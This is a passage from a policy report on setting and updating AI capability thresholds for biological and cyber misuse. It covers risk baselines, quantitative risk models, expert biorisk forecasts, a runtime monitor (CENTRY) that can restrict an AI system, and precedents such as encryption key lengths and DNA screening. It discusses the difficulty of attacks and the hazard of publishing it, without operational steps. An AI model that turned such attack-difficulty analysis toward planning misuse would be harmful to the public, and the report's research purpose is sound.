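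None of the estimates is specific to biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data, which Z.AI's framework describes as one of the most durable defences for open-weight models. Open-weight models might therefore lag further behind in dangerous areas of biology than in general ability, but only if their developers use such filters.

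The comparisons of ability also leave out price. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for the older, closed Claude Opus 4.5. An open-weight model like this adds no new ability, but it makes the same ability about 45 times cheaper, so many more people can afford to use it heavily. A baseline that ignores price would leave out the kind of change that makes a fixed threshold go out of date.

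### Keeping track of the total

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about what affects the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. A developer could go further and report against both baselines. In the ten-release example, it would report for the last release that the new model added 10% to the existing risk and that AI had added 159% since the start. The smaller figure helps a company judge what one release changes, but it should not be enough to justify weaker safeguards when the larger figure is high.

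A fixed baseline gets harder to recreate over time. A trial needs a comparison group without AI, but people who have never learned anything from a chatbot are increasingly rare, and search engines now include AI answers in their results. Developers could record how today's comparison groups perform on standard tasks and reuse the results later, although these would become less comparable as laboratory equipment and school courses changed. A fixed baseline also doesn't account for inputs getting cheaper, so the total risk needs a separate estimate and limit.

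Agreeing on that limit in advance would stop the gradual drift. If a society decided to tolerate at most a 50% increase over the starting level, the fourth release in the table would be acceptable and the fifth would not. But the limit would restrict only the fifth developer, even though the first four had used nearly all of the allowed increase, so the fifth would have a strong reason to dispute the estimates. Any part of the increase that came from an open-weight model would be permanent.

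No company can enforce such a limit on its competitors. Anthropic suggests that third parties, probably including national regulators, should decide which developers must show that their systems are safe and whether those developers' arguments are good enough. It also wants countries to coordinate their rules so they don't compete by lowering standards. That would give someone the authority to consider the total, which no developer has now, but governments would still have to choose the limit.

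The limit would also have to allow time to respond. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. If closed models reach a dangerous cyber ability today and open-weight models follow in four to seven months, a defence that takes a year to build will come too late even if work starts now. Governments would therefore have to start preparing when models reach a lower level of ability than the one they want to guard against.

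## Deriving capability thresholds from estimates of risk

Koessler and colleagues propose setting capability thresholds by first deciding how much total risk is tolerable, then working out how capable a model can be before the risk exceeds that limit. A developer can use the resulting threshold to decide which models are safe to release. If attacks become easier for reasons other than the model's capability, the same calculation usually gives a lower threshold, even though the risk limit hasn't changed.

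Researchers have published several methods that could produce the risk estimates the calculation needs. So far, the estimates are more useful for judging which way a threshold should move than for deciding exactly where to set it.

### Working back from a risk limit

Under the proposal, a regulator or company first sets a limit on risk, expressed as the likelihood and severity of a harm. It then builds a model of how an AI system's abilities could lead to that harm. Finally, it identifies the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

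In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely that harm was. They warned that such thresholds can be too strict, because attackers may not have access to the model or society may have improved its defences. These thresholds are also hard to adjust when attackers' costs fall, because lower costs mainly affect the likelihood of an attack, which the developer has not estimated.

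The bicycle town can illustrate the calculation. It allows at most five extra thefts a year and has to decide what an app may do. Suppose that each ability in the table adds to the ones above it.

| What the app can do | Uplift | Extra thefts from 100 attempts | Extra thefts from 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the type of lock | 1 point | 1 | 2 |
| Recommend a tool | 3 points | 3 | 6 |
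| Coach the thief step by step | 5 points | 5 | 10 |

With 100 attempts a year, the town can tolerate all three abilities. When cheaper tools double the attempts, only the first ability stays within the limit. The capability threshold therefore moves down to recommending a tool, even though the apps are no better and the town still tolerates five extra thefts.

If cheaper tools replaced some of the app's help, the uplift would shrink and the town might be able to permit more. The town therefore has to re-estimate the uplift as well as count the attempts.

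Whether the limit applies to added or total risk also matters. If the town had capped total thefts at 15, the doubling of attempts would break the cap without any app, since 10% of 200 attempts is 20 thefts. No app would then be acceptable, even though banning apps wouldn't bring thefts back under the cap. Where AI adds to an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a limit on the increase. They would state it as an absolute amount because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

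A developer with separate thresholds for biology, chemistry and cyberattacks also has to divide the tolerable risk among them. The US aerospace industry once limited the risk from each of three rocket launch dangers, such as falling debris, to 30 in a million. It later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total.

The capability threshold also depends on the period the risk limit covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit the business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. If the limit covers a longer period, the threshold would have to account for future price falls. This matters most for open-weight models, which people can still use after prices have fallen.

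Other industries disagree widely on how much risk is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set a limit for AI. Until risk estimates become more reliable, they would use the limit to inform capability thresholds but not to determine them. They would also compare risk estimates directly with the limit when making major decisions, partly in case a capability threshold is out of date.

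### Multiplying attackers, attempts, success and damage

The most detailed method for estimating risk comes from the research organisation SaferAI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) calculates the risk from a particular kind of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

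Suppose that 20 thieves in the bicycle town make five attempts each a year, that 10% of attempts succeed, and that a bicycle is worth $300. Losses are then $3,000 a year. With the app, 15% of attempts succeed and losses rise to $4,500. If cheaper tools bring in another 20 thieves, losses reach $6,000 without the app and $9,000 with it, so the app adds $3,000 a year instead of $1,500.

For a real attack, analysts first estimate each factor without AI, mostly from past incidents, and break the chance of success down into the chance of completing each step. They then ask experts how AI would change these estimates. For example, an expert might estimate how likely attackers would be to complete a step if they had a model that could reliably solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range.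 They then discuss their answers and can revise them.

A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to produce a range of possible annual damage for each level of AI ability. In principle, a regulator could set the capability threshold at the benchmark score where the expected damage first exceeds its limit.

The method has no separate variable for the attacker's costs. Murray and colleagues considered estimating the cost of each step but chose probability, because a single cost figure would have to combine time, money and knowledge. The method accounts for economic considerations elsewhere, for example in the number of attempts. If prices fell, an analyst could raise that number but would have to judge by how much. The method also doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although Murray and colleagues expect that easier attacks could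 attract more people. An analyst who updated only one of these could therefore underestimate the change in risk.

To check the process, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one risk model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that a reviewer can spot planted errors, but it doesn't show that the other nine estimates were right.

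### The method applied to cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from simple email fraud to espionage by states. The researchers measured AI ability with two benchmarks of 40 tasks each and expressed the harm in dollars a year. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model playing five cybersecurity experts, and one human expert reviewed its answers.

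The best AI of October 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but the risk appeared to fall in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The fall was also partly a statistical side effect, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

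In the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts' estimates of probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because these differences multiplied, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high.

The human experts also disagreed with each other far more about quantities than about probabilities, and the gap grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This makes it hard to account for falling costs, because cheaper inputs affect the number of attackers and attempts, which experts find hardest to estimate.

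Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think the results can help with comparisons, such as which risks to address first. They expect to revise or replace the risk models constantly as cybercrime changes. The benchmarks will also need replacing, because once a model can solve the hardest task in a benchmark, the method can't show how much more dangerous a better model would be.

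### Networks that update with new evidence

A Bayesian network could make revisions easier. It is a diagram of linked variables in which each link specifies how one variable's state affects the probabilities of another. Murray and colleagues use simple networks to combine their factors. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes larger networks that would continually incorporate new evidence.

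Suppose that employees open 10% of clumsy fraudulent emails and 30% of convincing ones. If 20% of the emails are convincing, employees open 14% overall (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10%). If new evidence shows that AI has raised the convincing share to 80%, the network's estimate rises to 26%. An analyst deriving a capability threshold needs to work backwards from an unacceptable result to the conditions that would produce it, and the network allows this too.

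The network's inputs would include benchmark scores, tests in which people try to misuse a model, records of real attacks and expert opinion. Its output could be the separate probabilities that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with email fraud but have not built a full working network. They suggest adapting seven tests of validity, including a test of whether the network can predict new incidents from earlier data.

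Cost could be one of the variables in the network. Jackson and colleagues include the availability and price of malicious AI services on black markets in their list of evidence on automated fraud. If such a service became cheaper, the network's estimate of the probability of more attacks could rise. Someone would still have to specify how much price affects the number of attacks and keep the prices up to date.

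Jackson and colleagues also found that two companies' cyber thresholds refer to costs. A model reaches the one set by the AI company Magic if it makes finding previously unknown software flaws at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker, or if it would give a talented computer science student a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure with three months and $1 million of computing. When computing gets cheaper, $1 million buys more, so a less capable model can reach the threshold.

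Meta's threat scenarios compare the cost of an automated attack with the black-market price of similar services. If that price fell, a model would have to automate the attack at a lower cost to meet the threshold, so the threshold would loosen just as attacks became more affordable. Including a cost figure in a threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that the threshold will tighten as attacks become more affordable.

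*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) applies similar mathematics to monitoring an AI system after its release. It defines risk as expected harm, which is the sum of the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. The software monitors the information the AI system receives and the actions it takes. It predicts the next interaction, compares the prediction with what happens, and updates its estimates of the risk from the system's training data, hardware and model. It then gives each of these parts a risk rating, compares the ratings with preset limits, and can restrict the AI system, for example by limiting its computing power.

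Banerjee and Raju prove that CENTRY can keep risk within the limits if its ratings are well calibrated and certain other assumptions hold, and they give an illustrative example. CENTRY tracks three parts, which do not include the attacker's costs or resources. "Hardware" means the computers that run the AI, not an attacker's equipment. If laboratory equipment got cheaper, the same chatbot answer could become more dangerous without any change in the conversations CENTRY observes. Banerjee and Raju say that users could add other sources of risk, such as the setting where people use the system. But CENTRY takes its risk limits as given and isn't designed to turn them into capability thresholds.

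### Expert estimates of epidemic risk

For biology, the closest thing to the estimates Koessler and colleagues need is a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how that risk would change if AI models gained certain abilities.

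*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a summary of the study, reports that the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had several stated abilities. One of those abilities was matching top virologists on a troubleshooting test, which o3 had already done. The increase of 1.2 percentage points corresponds to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Another summary, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, reports that the experts lowered their estimates almost to the original level when they assumed safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

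These estimates connect abilities and safeguards to a level of risk, as the proposal requires. If a government tolerated an increase of half a percentage point, the risk from the stated abilities would exceed its limit without safeguards but probably not with them.

The estimates don't separate the effect of input prices from other factors. Some experts may already have allowed for cheaper laboratory services by 2028, while others may not have considered them. If a developer adjusted the 1.5% upwards for falling costs, it could count the same change twice.

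The medians also don't show how much people disagree. In the institute's later survey about the Active Site trial, the middle half of the first estimates of a similar risk spanned a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues report that this range narrowed considerably after participants learned the trial's results and saw each other's forecasts. Participants may have converged because they had better evidence, but they may also have moved towards the group, so the narrower range isn't necessarily more accurate.

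### Rare catastrophes and divided experts

Nobody can check these estimates against a record of catastrophes. If the true annual risk were 0.3%, the chance of 20 years without such an epidemic would be 94%. At 1.5%, it would still be 74%. Two decades without one would therefore be weak evidence about which estimate was right, and AI and laboratory tools would have changed greatly in the meantime.

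Koessler and colleagues accept that unreliable estimates are the main weakness of risk thresholds. They recommend collecting data on near misses, small-scale harm and the conditions that make harm more likely. Murray and colleagues want to record predictions before future uplift studies and compare them with the results. In one such comparison, for the Active Site trial, superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. But predicting how novices will do in a laboratory is much easier than predicting whether anyone will start an epidemic, so forecasters who do well at the first task may not do well at the second.

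Checking individual steps is useful because errors multiply. If experts overestimated the chance of success at each of five steps by 50%, their estimate for the whole attack would be 7.6 times too high. Dividing an attack into steps can also leave out routes that nobody thought of, which would make the estimate too low. Jackson and colleagues favour Bayesian networks partly because they don't need a history of catastrophes, but the networks rely on expert opinion in place of the missing data.

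Disagreement is less damaging when estimates are used to adjust an existing threshold. In the bicycle town, doubling the attempts halves the permitted uplift whether the starting number is 100 or 10,000. Two experts who disagree widely about the number of attackers could therefore still agree on how much to tighten the threshold, if they agreed on the percentage increase in attackers. The new threshold would keep any error in the old one, but it would at least move in the right direction. Estimating relative changes is therefore a more realistic goal for now than estimating absolute risk.

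### Companies that grade themselves

A company that wants to release a model has a reason to estimate the risk as low. It can do so more easily without making an obvious error when the calculation is more uncertain. Koessler and colleagues warn that numbers can make such an estimate look more plausible.

Setting the limit before anyone estimates the risk prevents the company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but the company can still choose favourable estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require more outside assessors. Different people could also estimate different steps of an attack, so that no one could easily adjust their answer to reach a desired total.

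The necessary information is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about the number, resources and motives of possible attackers. It would make sense for a regulator to estimate how many more people could attempt an attack as costs fall, and give every developer the same figure. Developers would then find it harder to keep their thresholds loose by assuming that nothing outside the company had changed.

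### The hazard of publishing attack difficulty

A detailed estimate of how hard each step of an attack is could help defenders decide what to protect, but it could also show attackers which obstacles matter most. Updating the estimate regularly would make it more useful to both, because they would learn when an obstacle had become easier to overcome.

Murray and colleagues argue for publishing detailed figures because experts can then see exactly where they disagree and improve the estimates together. They released a full example of their ransomware model without AI. The case for openness is fairly strong for common cybercrime, since criminals already know a great deal about their own costs and success rates. It is weaker for biological weapons because very few people have experience making them, so a would-be attacker could learn much more from an expert ranking of the obstacles.

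The main hazard in publishing these estimates comes from the judgements that connect prices to attacks, such as how much each product contributes to the difficulty of an attack. Suppliers already publish the prices of ordinary laboratory products, so a chart of those prices would reveal little. A regulator could therefore publish the risk limit, the date of the latest review and whether the threshold should change, while keeping each product's contribution confidential.

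But secrecy makes errors harder to find, and outside researchers can't improve estimates they haven't seen. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to submit detailed risk estimates and the reasoning behind them. Independent specialists given confidential access could also check this material. Without such checks, the public would have to trust a company's conclusion about its own model with even less evidence than before.

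## How other fields adjust thresholds as technology gets cheaper

Since 2001, cryptographers have had a formula that accounts for attacks getting cheaper and gives the minimum safe length of an encryption key for each future year. Three other kinds of limit have no such formula, so officials or legislators have to decide on every change. The US government repeatedly raised its performance limits on exported computers, the European Union and California single out advanced AI models by the amount of computing used to train them, and the US planned to have DNA suppliers check shorter sequences from October 2026. Most of the pressure on the limits for exported computers and AI training has been to loosen them.

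### Key lengths that grow every year

Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number called a key. An attacker with no better method can try every possible key, and each extra bit (binary digit) doubles the number of possibilities. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government introduced in 1977, fixed the key length at 56 bits. The standard was due for review every five years, but the key was still 56 bits long in 1997, when a search spread across computers on the internet found a DES key in about four months.

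In 2001, Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, published minimum lengths for years up to 2050. For methods like DES, in which the sender and receiver share one key, the formula is

minimum bits = 56 + (y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10)

where y is the last year in which the message must stay secret. The formula starts from 1982 because Lenstra and Verheul assumed that DES was safe enough for ordinary commerce until then. They expected computing power per dollar to double every 18 months, which is two-thirds of a doubling a year. They also expected attackers' budgets to double every ten years, roughly as the US economy had. Each doubling lets an attacker try twice as many keys, and one more bit cancels it out, so the minimum rises by about 0.767 bits a year. A message that had to stay secret until 2020 needed 56 + 38 × 0.767, or 85.1 bits, which rounds up to 86.

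RSA, another common method, lets anyone encrypt a message with a published number. Breaking it means finding the two prime numbers whose product is that number, and mathematicians kept finding faster ways to do this. Lenstra and Verheul therefore added a third trend for RSA, in which better methods halve the effort of breaking it every 18 months. The resulting minimum length for the published number was 1,881 bits for 2020 and 2,236 bits for 2026.

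No regulator enforces these lengths. People who design encrypted products look up the length for the year they need, and they don't have to agree on how much danger is acceptable. Someone who trusted DES until 1995 can put 1995 in place of 1982, which lowers the minimum for 2005 from 74 bits to 64. The minimum then rises at the same rate with either year. Lenstra published a simpler version in 2004, with fewer assumptions for the user to set, and *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry and Bulens, 2020) offers it as a calculator.

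Lenstra and Verheul checked the computing trend against machines for finding DES keys, starting from a 1980 design that would have cost $50 million and taken two days. The trend implied that a $1 million machine would need about six hours in 1993, and a detailed design from that year needed 3.5 hours. For 1998, the trend implied 4.6 hours for $130,000, but the machine actually built for that price took 112 hours, about 24 times as long. An error of that size equals less than five bits of key length, or six years of the schedule.

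Users can also choose keys much longer than they currently need. When Lenstra and Verheul wrote, the successor to DES was about to appear with keys of at least 128 bits, a length their formula doesn't require until the mid-2070s. Long RSA keys are more of a burden, and Lenstra and Verheul estimated that keys adequate until 2040 would be 9 to 27 times slower to use than the 1,024-bit keys then popular. But they expected faster processors, which also help attackers, to make up for this slowdown within a few years, except in devices such as smartcards.

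Lenstra and Verheul avoided prices where they could, which is relevant to anyone who wants to index a capability threshold to prices. They made different encryption methods equally hard to break in computing effort rather than dollars, because a comparison in dollars depends on "subjective choices that change over time". To show how much these choices matter, they recalculated with a basic computer priced at $100, and the RSA minimum for 2020 fell from 1,881 bits to 1,472. They advised readers to take the conversion factor behind the lower figure "with a large grain of salt".

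### A discovery outside the schedule

Lenstra and Verheul warned that their approach could fail because "a single bright idea" might make an encryption method far weaker than expected. In the 1980s, a new type of attack suddenly broke a popular family of encryption methods. Lenstra and Verheul also left quantum computers out of their forecasts. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and the similar methods they studied, and slightly longer keys would not help.

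The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has responded to quantum computers with a schedule for replacing vulnerable cryptographic methods altogether. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out the schedule and identifies the vulnerable standards and their post-quantum replacements. NIST will disallow the vulnerable methods after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Federal agencies have earlier milestones of 2030 for the methods that establish shared keys and 2031 for digital signatures.

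NIST published the schedule on October 27, 2026. Five weeks later, the National Security Agency pressed operators of the most sensitive US government systems to move faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that, while testing unreleased AI models, each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both are bringing forward their own switch to the new standards from "several years out" to the first half of 2027.

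The companies say that the weaknesses have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. Computing costs did not fall when the researchers found them, so a forecaster tracking those costs would have had no warning. Lenstra and Verheul's allowance for progress in code-breaking would not have helped much either, because it assumes steady progress, whereas a flaw in the underlying mathematics can remove many years of protection at once.

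Anthropic and OpenAI can switch quickly because the replacement already exists. NIST's new standards rely on different mathematics, which doesn't share these weaknesses, so preparing for quantum computers also prepared people for an unrelated discovery. The new standards may not last indefinitely. In separate research, Anthropic found a method that weakens the mathematics behind two of them, although it poses no practical danger. An executive at a security company told Otto that the priority was "crypto-agility", which means knowing where an organisation uses each cryptographic method and being able to replace it without disrupting the business.

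### Computer export limits

From the 1990s, the US required a licence to export computers above a performance limit to countries such as China and Russia. The limit was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The President set it and had to justify changes to Congress.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| Before the 1999 change | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
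| 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, later 6,500 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| Before the 2002 change | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit for civilian buyers thus rose 27-fold in about two and a half years. Computing power would only have tripled in that time if it had doubled every 18 months, as Lenstra and Verheul assumed. The limit rose faster partly because manufacturers were putting more processors into each machine. According to IT World Canada, the government predicted in a report to Congress in late 2001 that large numbers of powerful computers would reach the market in early 2002, mainly systems that could hold 32 of Intel's new chips. The administration concluded that if American companies didn't export such machines, buyers would get them from other countries.

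Changes could also take time. When the government raised the limits in 1999, the increase for military buyers could not take effect until about 180 days after a report to Congress, according to *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy*. A further increase for all buyers followed just over a year after that report.

Cheaper computing led to looser export limits but longer keys. A longer key restores protection that cheaper computers have taken away. An export limit protects only while buyers can't get an equivalent elsewhere. Once they could, keeping the old limit would mostly have cost American manufacturers sales. Loosening a limit for this reason doesn't mean that the technology has become harmless.

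GAO, Congress's audit agency, repeatedly found that the government had not justified its changes to export controls on computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) concluded that the 1996 relaxation relied on a Stanford University study with significant limitations. The study lacked evidence that the computers were too widely available to control, and it did not assess what countries of concern could do with them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), which reviewed the latest increase in the threshold, noted that the government's justification had focused on availability. It called for more thorough analysis.

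MTOPS, the unit used to set the limit, failed too, because a buyer could link many ordinary computers, each far below the limit, into a cluster. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts such a cluster as a high-performance computer. GAO reported that clustering had made the controls ineffective at keeping this kind of computing power from countries of concern, and called MTOPS "outdated and invalid". The government replaced MTOPS with Weighted TeraFlops, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the justification for the threshold still didn't fully meet the requirements of a 1998 law.

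Capability thresholds have the same weakness when a developer tests a model alone but people combine it with other models and tools. Changing the number in the threshold wouldn't help, because the developer would still be testing the model alone.

### Limits on training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, which puts the model in the Act's most closely regulated group. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, at 10^26. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training and, unlike a model's capabilities, it is known as soon as training ends.

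As technology improves, a fixed computing limit can miss capable models and include ordinary ones. Suppose that better training methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train in 2023 would take 5 × 10^24 in 2026. That is half the EU limit, so the presumption would no longer cover an equally capable model. As chips get cheaper, more developers can also afford to exceed the limit with models that are far from the most advanced.

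Lawmakers anticipated some of this. *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024) requires the European Commission to amend the limit when necessary to account for better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can do so by delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. California's law requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but leaves the changes to the legislature.

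Any change to the EU's limit is meant "to reflect the state of the art", which could mean raising or lowering it. To keep covering models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of 2023, the EU should lower the limit as training becomes more efficient. To cover only the most advanced models of the day, it should usually raise the limit, but this approach has the same weakness as a post-AI baseline.

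So far, governments have mainly asked for a higher limit. France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the limit and giving developers a way to contest how the law classifies their models. The Commission planned to brief EU countries in September 2025 on how it would update the limit. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass the limit within months.

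The Commission has the authority and a clear reason to adjust the threshold, but no formula or deadline for doing so. Any number it chose would help some companies and burden others, so a technical adjustment becomes a political negotiation. A regulator has to set one number for everyone, whereas Lenstra and Verheul's readers can each choose their own key length without having to agree.

### The minimum length for DNA screening

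The US rule on screening DNA orders is the closest precedent in biology, and the only one of the three government limits that was due to become stricter. Under the rule, suppliers should check whether any ordered sequence above a minimum length matches one from a dangerous organism or toxin. Officials set the minimum at 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA), falling to 50 on October 13, 2026, according to the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University.

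The change was a single step on a date fixed in advance, three years to the day after the health department (HHS) published its voluntary guidance for suppliers and customers, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), in the Federal Register. Suppliers therefore had time to prepare. The change did not depend on the price of DNA, and there was no formula for further steps.

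When the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) announced its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), it gave broad reasons for the policy. It wanted suppliers to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, and it presented the framework as a way to manage the risks of AI so that the country could benefit from AI in synthetic biology. These are good reasons to screen orders, but they don't explain why the minimum should be 50 nucleotides or why it should change in 2026. A future official would have trouble using them to decide whether 50 was still right.

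The government enforced the framework through research funding. Scientists with federal life-science grants could buy synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. The requirement was quick to introduce because it didn't need a new law, but it was also easy to withdraw. On May 5, 2025, an executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the earlier requirement as countermanded and the path forward as uncertain.

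In September 2026, a month before the minimum was due to fall, the government was still promising on its policy page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, to post an update once a new framework was available. No new framework appears to have come out before the planned date. Other proposals have kept the figure of 50 nucleotides. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes executive actions, bills and industry standards as converging on it. In June, life scientists, security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), calling for a legal requirement to screen.

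### What indexing depends on

The table compares the four precedents.

| Limit | Quantity tracked | Rule for change | Who applies it | Changes | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key lengths | Bits | Yearly formula | Designers of encrypted products | Every year; simpler formula in 2004 | Cannot anticipate mathematical discoveries |
| Computer exports | Operations per second | President decides and justifies it to Congress | US government and exporters | At least five increases, 1996–2002; later a new unit | Buyers could link smaller machines |
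| AI training | Total operations | European Commission or California legislature decides | Regulators and AI developers | None in the EU by April 2026 | Ability per operation keeps changing |
| DNA screening | Nucleotides | One step on a fixed date | Suppliers to federally funded scientists | One planned, then left uncertain | A new government withdrew the framework |

The key-length formula works because each extra bit doubles the work for any attacker who has to try every key, whatever the year. Biological thresholds have no comparable rule, because a fall in the price of one input doesn't change the difficulty by a fixed amount. Cybersecurity is closer to cryptography. A threshold could specify a cost per successful attack on a simulated network, and a model would cross it when cheaper computing brought the cost below that level.

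Forecast errors also do much less damage in cryptography. Five extra bits cover a 24-fold error, and most users never notice them. Forecasts of DNA sequencing costs have been wrong by similar or larger factors, but adding a 24-fold margin to a capability threshold would require a developer to apply strict safeguards to much less capable models, and those safeguards also hinder legitimate users.

Indexing requires a test precise enough to measure the adjusted limit. Anyone can read the length of a key, but measuring uplift requires a trial. Suppose that attempts in the bicycle town grow by 10% a year, so the permitted uplift falls from 5 points to 3.1 after five years (5 ÷ 1.1^5). If 10% of thieves succeed without the app, a trial needs about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point uplift, and about 1,660 for a 3.1-point uplift, far more than Active Site's trial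 had. A formula could therefore produce a new limit every year that no developer could test for.

Outsiders can also check the assumptions behind key lengths. Anyone can try to break a DES or RSA key and announce the result, and Lenstra and Verheul used such results as starting points for their estimates. They thought secret work was probably many years ahead of published attacks. Nobody can run a public contest like this for biological attacks.

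Incentives matter as much as measurement. A company that chooses a short encryption key puts its own secrets at risk, so it has a reason to follow the formula even though nobody enforces it. But most of the harm from a misused AI model would fall on people outside the company that made it. The same was true of misused computer exports, and the limits on those exports went up. An AI developer that chose its own index could pick whichever price had fallen least, so somebody without a commercial interest in the result should choose the index and publish the figures.

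What happens when nobody acts also matters a great deal. Key lengths rise every year unless a user decides otherwise, whereas the EU's training limit stays the same until the Commission changes it. Export limits also stayed the same by default, but exporters had a reason to ask for changes. Few companies would gain by asking for a stricter capability threshold when laboratory equipment gets cheaper. A policy could tighten the threshold by a modest step on a fixed date unless an independent reviewer finds that attacks have not become easier. The step could be too large or too small, and it might never take effect if the body that set it can withdraw it, as the DNA screening rule shows. A developer can rewrite its own policy even more easily than a government can replace an executive order. Putting the step into law would make it harder to withdraw, but also slower to correct.

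Fixed dates would also need an exception for sudden changes, such as the discoveries announced in December 2026 or a new kind of sequencing machine. The exception is useful only if stronger protection is ready. NIST had finished its replacement standards before anyone reported the new weaknesses. An AI developer would similarly need to build and test the next level of safeguards before the threshold tightens. Otherwise, it could respond only by restricting its models or pausing work on them.
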